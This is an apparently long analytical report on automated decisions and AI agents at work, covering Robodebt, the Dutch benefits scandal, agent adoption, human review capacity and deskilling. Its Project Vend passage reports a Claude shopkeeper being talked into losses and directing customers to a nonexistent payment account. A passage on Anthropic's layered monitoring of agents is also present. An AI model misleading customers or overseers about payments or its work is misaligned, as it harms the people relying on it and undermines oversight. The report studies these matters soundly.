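The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials who noticed a mismatch had previously looked for evidence before claiming a debt, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to show that the averaged figure was wrong, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the averaged figure could become a debt. By contrast, the EU's platform directive requires a platform that controls someone's work to prove that the person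 is not its employee.

Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of roughly $4,000 each. The official inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

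The software did its arithmetic correctly but followed a wrong rule that people had chosen. Employees of the Department of Human Services devised the scheme and put it to two ministers in February 2015, according to a passage from the inquiry's report reproduced by North Coast Voices, a political blog. Government lawyers had already advised that this kind of averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said that no new legislation was needed.

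More warnings followed. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, repeatedly ruled against income averaging. The department could accept defeat in one case and keep using averaging in others. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level rulings, so other recipients could not easily rely on them. In 2018 an outside law firm gave officials draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but they never had it finalised. The scheme ended only after the government faced a test case in the Federal Court, where it conceded in November 2019 that it had no lawful basis for the debt.

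The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several of its 57 recommendations address particular failures. They would require proposals to ministers to state whether the law has to change, stop officials from leaving legal advice in draft without recording why, and make the tribunal's important first-level rulings public. Only two deal directly with automated decisions, calling for plain explanations, a clear route to review, algorithms that independent experts can examine and a body with the power to audit them.

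### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an advance towards childcare and settles the exact amount later. In the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than was fair. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

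A risk model trained on earlier cases scored applications, and officials investigated those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials received no explanation for a high score, so they could not tell whether it reflected a doubtful document or a foreign passport.

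The risk model was only one of the ways families got into trouble. A team of officials also investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, and stopped payments to the agencies' clients as a group before anyone had established what each family had done. The Data Protection Authority found that officials also used nationality when they searched for organised fraud, so the discrimination did not come from the software alone.

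The size of the repayments ruined many families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of their share, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, of which the benefit covered €9,000, and a mother could prove only €800 of her €1,000 share. She had documented 98% of the cost, so a proportionate rule would make her repay 2% of the benefit, or €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €9,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

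People, not an algorithm, had produced this rule. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a gang exposed weaknesses in the benefits system in 2013. Parliament's benefits law lacked the kind of hardship clause that Bovens and Zouridis had recommended in 2002, and the tax authority read the law in the harshest way. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading for years, until October 2019. The parliamentary committee concluded that the law had not required such severity, and criticised the courts, ministers, officials and parliament itself.

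As in Australia, people inside and outside the system had warned of problems. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one of the group investigations and recommended compensation. The same year, a senior lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly in that investigation and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

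### Would more people have helped?

Both schemes involved people. Australian staff answered calls from recipients, tribunal members heard appeals, and Dutch officials opened the files that the risk model selected. Whether more staff would have helped depends on what they could have found out and changed.

In Australia, an official who had to obtain pay records before raising a debt would have caught many of the errors, much as child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong scores by consulting the original data. An official who had no access to pay records and was ordered to apply the averaged figure would have reached the same wrong answer as the software. If checking the records took two hours a case, 400,000 cases would have needed 800,000 hours, or about 110 full-time officials over the life of the scheme, which a national government can afford. But the checks would probably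 also have eliminated many of the debts, and with them much of the money that ministers expected to recover.

Adding reviewers would have done less to help Dutch parents. A careful official might have noticed that a mother was only €200 short, but could not have helped her while the official's superiors and the highest court insisted on full repayment. Those parents needed somebody with the power to change the rule. An official who knew why the model had flagged a file could at least have discounted a score based on nationality.

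The Australian tribunal members had the facts and the authority to overturn debts, and they did so. Their rulings protected the people who appealed, but most recipients never appealed, and the rule continued to apply to them. The royal commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, so that a fault in one case could lead them to examine the rule.

Slower work might have limited the damage from a bad rule. Clerks who averaged incomes by hand would also have produced unlawful debts, but fewer of them before the 2019 court case, and they would have seen the results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff", which suggests that the department had not listened well to the people who dealt with recipients.

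### What changes with more capable AI

Robodebt relied on data matching and division, and the Dutch risk model was simple by current standards, so neither case shows how often a modern AI system would misjudge a claim. A model that can read payslips and write to employers might have worked out the Australian woman's fortnightly earnings at little cost, which would have removed the practical excuse for averaging.

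More capable AI would not have removed the institutional failures. Officials could still have set a better system to treat an unanswered letter as proof of debt, and a more accurate risk model would still have exposed Dutch parents to all-or-nothing recovery of their benefits. More capable AI could even make a bad policy harder to challenge, because it can write a fluent, personal justification for every wrong decision. The Robodebt formula was simple enough for a lawyer or tribunal member to test with a calculator. If a model weighs hundreds of facts in a way that nobody can state as a rule, a claimant's lawyer may not be able to show that the decision in her case is wrong, let alone that thousands of other decisions share the same fault.

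## Are today's AI agents working alongside staff or replacing them?

The software behind Robodebt applied one formula to every file. An AI agent can read the file, decide what to look up next, and write and run a program, so an organisation can give it a whole assignment instead of a single calculation. Many companies began doing this in 2025 and 2026, and most added agents to their existing staff. In software and AI research, where agents have taken on the most work, people now write little of the code and leave part of the checking to machines.

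Figures on whether agents work alongside staff or replace them are easy to misread, because a count of the lines AI wrote doesn't show which is happening. If an engineer sets an agent's assignment, redirects it halfway or rejects the result, the agent is integrated into her work, even if it wrote every line. If the code goes into the product before anyone has read it, AI has replaced people in checking code. A firm that stops hiring beginners because agents do their work has replaced a job without dismissing anyone. Most of the figures are also self-reported, and the most detailed ones come from companies that sell agents.

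### Wide use, little extra profit

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their companies were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling means they had moved beyond trials in at least one part of the business. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%.

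Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% credited it with any effect on operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. A person who finishes a report early may have nothing profitable to do with the time saved. Running costs matter too, and one in five respondents said their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of them. People may also overrate their own productivity. Executives and senior managers made up 72% of those who described how AI affected their own work, and they reported fewer strains, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, than middle managers and ordinary staff (31% against 47%).

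Jobs have changed less than managers predicted. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had done so, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%. The last forecast was more than twice the share that later reported cuts, so this one may also be too high.

Some of the replacement may also not show up in a firm's own payroll. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software because its staff could build it with coding agents. If that becomes common, programmers and salespeople at the suppliers will lose work, while the firms using the agents report no job losses.

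Records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, provide another measure. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), 57% of use in early 2025 counted as augmentation, in which a person and Claude worked on a task together, and 43% as automation, in which Claude did the task itself. These categories don't match integration and replacement. A lawyer who has Claude summarise a contract counts under automation, even though she still decides what to tell her client. People have since handed over longer pieces of work. According to Anthropic, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

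### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies have gone furthest in using AI agents. Their staff get the newest models first, and much of what they produce is code, which a computer can test within minutes. But these companies also have reasons to make their products look useful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released some of its figures.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives its count of code up to May 2026, and Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a later count from Anthropic's share filing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's index of how far it has automated its research. OpenAI published similar measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). All the figures in the table are self-reported.

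| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026); over 90% (September 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agent workdays for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

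Anthropic's index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no person). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or 4 by August, and none had reached level 5.

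On these figures, Anthropic's research is still a case of integration if the supervisors influence the outcome, which the index doesn't measure. A researcher who approves everything Claude produces and one who sends half of it back could both be supervising at level 4. OpenAI's data provide more direct evidence. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. In the rest, a person influenced the work only by assigning it and deciding what to do with the result. An AI classifier produced these counts, and an intervention could be anything from a small clarification to a correction that kept the task from failing.

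The division of work is changing fast. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the index at 1% in March, so it rose by about 25 points in five months. At that rate, Claude would lead all of the measured work about 15 months later. But the tasks that were easiest to hand over probably went first, so the rest may take much longer.

Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. In one project, Anthropic asked how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, and scored answers by how much they closed the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people picked the question and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result also did not carry over cleanly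 to full-size models.

Another Anthropic test compared people's research decisions with Claude's. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Its best model of April 2026 did better than the researcher 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude also judged the answers, and Anthropic chose the moments after seeing how they turned out, so averaging the two results would not give a meaningful overall score. The results suggest that researchers would gain from taking Claude's advice at the right moments, if they could recognise those moments in time.

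OpenAI says that in September 2026 it achieved a "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that, according to Fortune, could set its own research questions. People would then do even less of the work, perhaps only choosing the overall aims and keeping the power to stop it.

### Forty-five times the code

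Output has grown much faster than results. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's share filing gives an average of more than 45 times for the three months to September. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a few heavy users can raise an average without changing what is typical. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

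METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, made a far lower estimate of Anthropic's progress after studying the company from August to October 2026 with access to staff and unreleased results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

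METR also concluded that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. This is better evidence than the company's own account, but it isn't fully independent, because Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published report and did remove most of the evidence METR found most useful. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected that the company's employee survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

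Amdahl's law could explain why 45 times as much code came with only twice the progress, since researchers also need computing power for experiments, good ideas and time to understand the results. The same seems to be true outside the laboratories, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased the number of software releases.

### Where the work piles up

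Before new code is added to a product, a colleague usually reads it to catch mistakes. Anthropic says this review has become a bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing code, eight times as much code would fill her eight-hour day. With 45 times as much, she would have to review in under 11 minutes what used to take an hour, even if she did nothing else all day.

One solution is to have AI do the reviewing, and Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed code change before it is accepted. When the company tested the tool on past code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures on its website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is a useful addition to human review. It looks less useful as a replacement, because it would have missed the other two-thirds, and the test doesn't measure how well it catches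 the bugs that engineers normally find.

Some firms have let AI replace people in code review anyway. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a medium-sized company whose managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review doubled too, and AI largely took over reviewing it, although managers had asked only for more code. The software company StrongDM made the same change deliberately, telling its agents that humans must not review code. Its staff can still decide what the software should do.

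Reviewers can also keep their jobs but lose influence. In *Level Up!*, developers said the extra load could tire them and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI in their reviews said it improved quality and speed, for instance by explaining a change or pointing out which parts needed attention. A reviewer who uses AI to find the risky tenth of a change and reads it properly may have more influence than one who skims everything.

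People who don't write code face the same pressure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that by August the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything these agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. The agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

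Employees responded by managing their agents more systematically. Work such as setting up agents and building tools to monitor them, which the study calls "meta-work", grew from 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, notes that time in meetings also rose by 20%, and that output grew 5.1 times for code changes, 3.1 times for contracts and 1.7 times for sales deals. Dependence on outsiders could explain this order, since a customer has to agree to every deal, but the study doesn't establish that it does.

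Human review has also moved to the end of a series of automated checks. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment. One monitoring program screened every action before the agent carried it out. A second examined records of finished work and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. Whether reviewing so few is enough depends on how well the programs select them.

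### A teammate and a shopkeeper

Unlike company statistics, an experiment can show what would have happened without AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI chat assistant. Each pair had one specialist in research and one in sales or marketing. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

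Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Among people using AI, then, adding a second person raised the average score by only 0.02 standard deviations. AI also narrowed the difference between professions. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and marketing staff commercial ones, but with it both groups proposed a more even mix.

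A manager could read this result as integration, because every participant did better with the assistant and kept control of the proposal, or as a reason to assign one person where she used to assign two. The best argument for keeping the pairs is that pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, which matters more than average quality to a company that will develop only a few ideas. The experiment lasted a day and used a chat assistant that answered questions, so it provides little evidence about agents that work for hours on their own, or about what colleagues learn from each other over years.

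Anthropic tried something closer to full replacement in Project Vend, which it ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. For about a month in 2025, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, finding suppliers, setting prices and messaging customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. It also told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

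In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models with better tools for tracking stock and customers. It spread to other offices and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, but it helped little because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Set procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more, roughly as March and Simon would have predicted for a human office. People still had to catch some errors. When the agent was about to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts.

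The shop in this trial was unusual because its customers worked for the company that built the agent running it. They enjoyed trying to trick the agent, which made its job harder, but they also corrected it, and its mistakes did them little harm. The trial shows fairly well how an agent fails when it has to run something for weeks, but it is poor evidence of how many shopkeepers will keep their jobs.

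### The jobs that firms stop filling

Replacement may appear first in hiring, since a firm can leave a post empty more easily than it can dismiss someone. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14% between early 2025 and mid-2026. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

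The company's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and its technical hiring increased. Because the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, the number of junior hires dropped only if total technical hiring less than tripled. Fast growth may have led the company to favour experienced people, who need less training. The managers' answers suggest that AI also contributed to the fall in the junior share, but don't show how much.

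Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, expressed a similar view in The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, saying that for most tasks he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern. This is one person's opinion of his employer's product, but people in his position decide whether interns get hired.

Payroll records cover far more firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from ADP, an American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, even after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Their August 2026 update again reports a gap for young workers.

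Firms may have hired fewer beginners because of remote work rather than AI. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, and beginners are hard to train at a distance. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the pattern remained when they excluded occupations suited to remote work, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which could explain some of the decline. The payroll data don't record whether agents took over the tasks that new hires would have done.

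Having fewer beginners would be a problem even for firms that want to keep people in charge. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise. People have usually acquired that judgement by doing junior work and asking colleagues for help, and both are becoming rarer. OpenAI staff find agents good at troubleshooting, and fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams helped with technical problems. One team has dropped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. An Anthropic employee described each small favour that Claude does in place of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration". A laboratory that hires only experienced engineers relies on others to train them, just as Hutchins's ship would rely on others to train its senior navigators if it had no bearing takers.

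## Can people oversee the machines they work with?

An engineer who supervises a dozen AI agents has the right to reject anything they produce, and a benefits clerk who reviews software's decisions has the right to overturn any of them. Neither right guarantees much influence, because a person has to know something about a case before she can usefully object. Organisations have long had the same problem with human subordinates.

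### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the gap between the formal right to decide and real authority over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and often approve whatever their divisions propose. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because her own uninformed choice would probably be worse.

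In the model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among projects whose values neither knows at first. The principal learns the values with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If she learns them, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only he learns them, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. That project is worth a × B to her on average, where a measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, a is the probability that both prefer the same project. If neither learns the values, no project goes ahead.

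Informing herself takes effort. If the effort costs her cE²/2, so that each further step towards certainty costs more than the last, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eaB − cE²/2.

She goes on looking into the matter until a little more effort costs as much as it gains, which gives

E = (1 − ae)B/c.

So she informs herself less often when the agent is better informed, when she trusts him more, or when checking takes more effort. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes better informed, with B and c both set to 1 and a set to 0.9.

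| | Agent informed 50% of the time | Agent informed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Principal informed (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| Agent has real authority, (1 − E)e | 22.5% | 81% |
| Agent gets a project she would not have chosen | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Neither informed | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The principal has lost most of her influence without giving up any rights, and she is better off. Nearly four times as many decisions go against her wishes, but she misses far fewer opportunities and puts in less effort. Telling her to be more careful won't change much, because she is already doing what benefits her most.

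Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person, so applying their model to software is an analogy, not one of their results. The analogy fails in part because software doesn't get discouraged. A subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to look for good projects, so in the full model his effort, e, falls when the boss's effort, E, rises, and the boss gains something by interfering less. That reason for restraint doesn't apply to software. But checking software still takes effort, and the better the software is, the less a person gains by checking it.

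In this analogy, the outcome also depends heavily on a, which the principal has to guess. Suppose the head of the benefits office thinks the software's target agrees with parliament's wishes in 90% of cases, but the true figure is 50%. She will look into only 14.5% of cases, which makes her less likely to discover her mistake, and about 41% of all decisions will go against what she would have chosen. If she had known the true figure, she would have looked into more than half of cases and cut the share of such decisions to 23%.

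Overload and urgency make it harder for a principal to check an agent's work, and so shift real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved and then have time only to approve it. A principal can also let the agent act first and reverse the decision afterwards, as an office does when it audits a sample of decisions already in force. The principal will then reverse only mistakes that cost more than the reversal. If reopening a paid claim costs the office £150, an error of £100 may stand even after a clerk has found it.

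### A good machine and a lazy colleague

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same model to AI but assigned the roles differently. In their version, the AI informs the principal at no extra cost, and the agent is a person who chooses how hard to work. The more often the AI finds the answer, the less the person's effort matters, so the person may "fall asleep at the wheel".

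In one simple version, the AI has the final say and finds the answer with probability E, and the person's effort falls until he finds it with probability 1 − E. If the best choice is worth 1 to the principal and the person's choice is worth 0.9, her payoff is E + 0.9(1 − E)². Without AI she gets 0.9. With an AI that finds the answer half the time she gets 0.725, because the person does half as much work. She does better with the AI than without it only if it finds the answer more than about 89% of the time. If the person has the final say instead, that threshold is 90%.

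Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sensibly choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose mistakes annoy its staff, so that staff keep making an effort. This makes sense only if people would cut their effort sharply when given a better AI. If their effort would barely change, the better AI is always the better choice. The paper has no data on which case is more common. The radiologists who gave an AI's estimates too little weight had certainly not stopped paying attention, though they knew they were in an experiment.

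*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) considers what happens if a person's judgement gets worse as she has to monitor more situations, and calls the result "real machine authority". This analysis fits the office where one clerk watches over many cases. The abstract adds that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

### Seven minutes a claim

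If the benefits office keeps ten reviewers, and each has 120 hours a month left for reading claims after meetings, training and leave, together they have 72,000 minutes a month. That allows 7.2 minutes for each of 10,000 claims, about a third of the time a clerk needed to decide a claim from scratch. If the number of claims rises tenfold, the reviewers have 43 seconds for each claim.

The number of people who qualify for benefits probably won't rise that much, but the number of decisions could. Cheap software lets an office recheck every award each month instead of once a year, and claimants may use their own AI agents to apply and appeal. To keep review time at 7.2 minutes for each of 100,000 decisions, the office would need 100 reviewers, more than four times the 22 clerks it had before it bought the software.

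These averages don't include the extra time it takes to overturn a decision. A reviewer can approve a decision with one click, but to overturn it she has to work out the right answer and write down her reasons, which might take another twenty minutes. If the software gets 10% of claims wrong and reviewers catch every error, the 1,000 corrections take 20,000 minutes, and the time left for reading each claim falls to 5.2 minutes. With 100,000 claims, correcting the 10,000 errors would take 200,000 minutes, nearly three times what the ten reviewers have, so they would have to let most of the errors stand even if they could spot each one at a glance.

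Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says real overseers are in much the same position. *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a university news item, quotes him as saying they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

### What a sample can find

Ten reviewers could instead spend twenty minutes on each of 3,600 claims a month and leave the rest unreviewed. Many audits are much smaller. If a fault affects a share p of all claims, the chance that a random sample of n claims includes at least one faulty claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

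| Share of claims affected | Chance that 300 audited claims include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

An office that audits 300 claims a month would need about 100 months, more than eight years, to have a 95% chance of finding the rarest of these faults. At one wrong decision a month, the software would have harmed about 100 people by then. That may be tolerable if the fault delays a payment by a day, but not if it cuts off somebody's only income.

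All these figures assume that the auditor recognises the fault when she sees it. If she notices only half the instances of a 1-in-100 fault, her chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%. Some faults do not show in the file. An auditor who has never heard of the August layoffs would think the refusal of a cannery worker's claim was correct, however many claims she read.

An auditor can improve her chances of finding an error by choosing which files to read. If the one wrong decision each month always falls among the 100 claimants with income from abroad, and she reads all 100 of their files, she will read the file that contains it. But she has to suspect that group first. Complaints and appeals can point her to it, so an office that makes it hard to appeal also makes its audits less useful.

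### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand, rather than eliminate, the problems with its human operators. The usual approach left operators responsible for abnormal conditions. They mostly watch a system that runs well without them, but occasionally have to take over when it fails, using skills that the automation has stopped them from practising. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

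The benefits office would have the same problem. Each of its 22 clerks used to decide about 450 claims a month. If the software now decides 98% of claims and passes the other 200 to ten reviewers, each reviewer decides 20. A beginner would need almost two years to decide as many claims as her predecessor did in a month. She would also rarely see an ordinary claim, and people notice strange claims by knowing what ordinary ones look like. If the software then broke down, the office would have about 10,000 claims a month to decide with fewer than half as many people as before, and hardly any of them would have had enough recent practice.

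Existing staff still have the skills they learned before the new system arrived, so an office may not notice this problem for years. Early results can therefore make oversight look more reliable than it will be once those people retire.

### Do experts lose their skill?

Researchers have had a chance to measure the loss of skill directly in doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctor looks through a camera for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. They asked how doctors who had become used to the software performed without it.

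Four Polish clinics introduced the AI software in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. In the three months before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate in the 648 examinations they did without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

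Together, these figures imply that a clinic would have to use the software in at least 43% of examinations to find adenomas in more patients overall than it had without the software. This is a rough guide because the gain and the loss come from different clinics.

The loss is uncertain, because the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to use AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the periods. In the second, for example, more were men and more had sedation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age, but other differences may have contributed. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change significantly, so the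 doctors may mostly have missed less serious growths.

It would also be surprising if people with 28 years' experience lost their skill in three months, and they may have lost concentration instead. Zhou mentions an earlier eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less far across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marks might keep looking in the same narrow way on days when no marks appear.

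A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, but the change from start to finish was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

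This result has weaknesses too. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, which made a modest loss of skill hard to detect. They had also gained well over a year's practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

The two studies can both be right because they measured doctors at different stages. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital deciding whether to try the software, but it is less reassuring for an office that counts on its staff to take over in an emergency,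 because they have to manage without the software on the day it fails.

### An AI with a job title

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group's research institute, reports a survey of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on such charts. In one example from the paper, an agent called Heath Ledger matches each of a finance department's invoices to a purchase order and recommends what to do, but only a human manager can release the money.

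The researchers tested whether calling AI an employee changes how carefully managers check its work. They gave managers the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors, but told some that an AI tool had produced them, others that an AI employee had, and the rest that a human employee had. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that managers had 20 minutes to check as many documents as they could, and that the experiment produced 813 usable responses.

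Across all managers, labelling the work as an AI employee's rather than an AI tool's made no statistically significant difference. But among managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents, those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from an AI tool. This drop of 7 percentage points implies that they caught about 37% of errors instead of 44%. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for another review, and they assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

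Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge" between whoever people hold responsible and whoever an organisation can call to account. A company can't fine an AI agent or withhold its bonus. One manager told them that after a mistake "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". They connect this to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, since the manager has the formal right to approve the work but the label may move real authority to the agent.

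The evidence is fairly thin. If 23% of the usable responses also came from organisations with AI on the chart, the striking results come from about 190 people split into three groups. The researchers also didn't choose which organisations put AI on their charts. Those organisations tended to be larger and keener on AI, and their managers were more often in junior management roles, so the chart may not be the reason the label mattered there. But the labels were randomly assigned, so the label probably did cause the difference among those managers.

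Asking for another review can be part of good oversight. If a second manager also caught 37% of errors, independently of the first, the two would catch about 60% between them, more than one careful manager did. But a second review takes more time, which reviewers already lack, and the second manager may relax because somebody has looked before her. Krass reports that 98% of managers in a control group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost.

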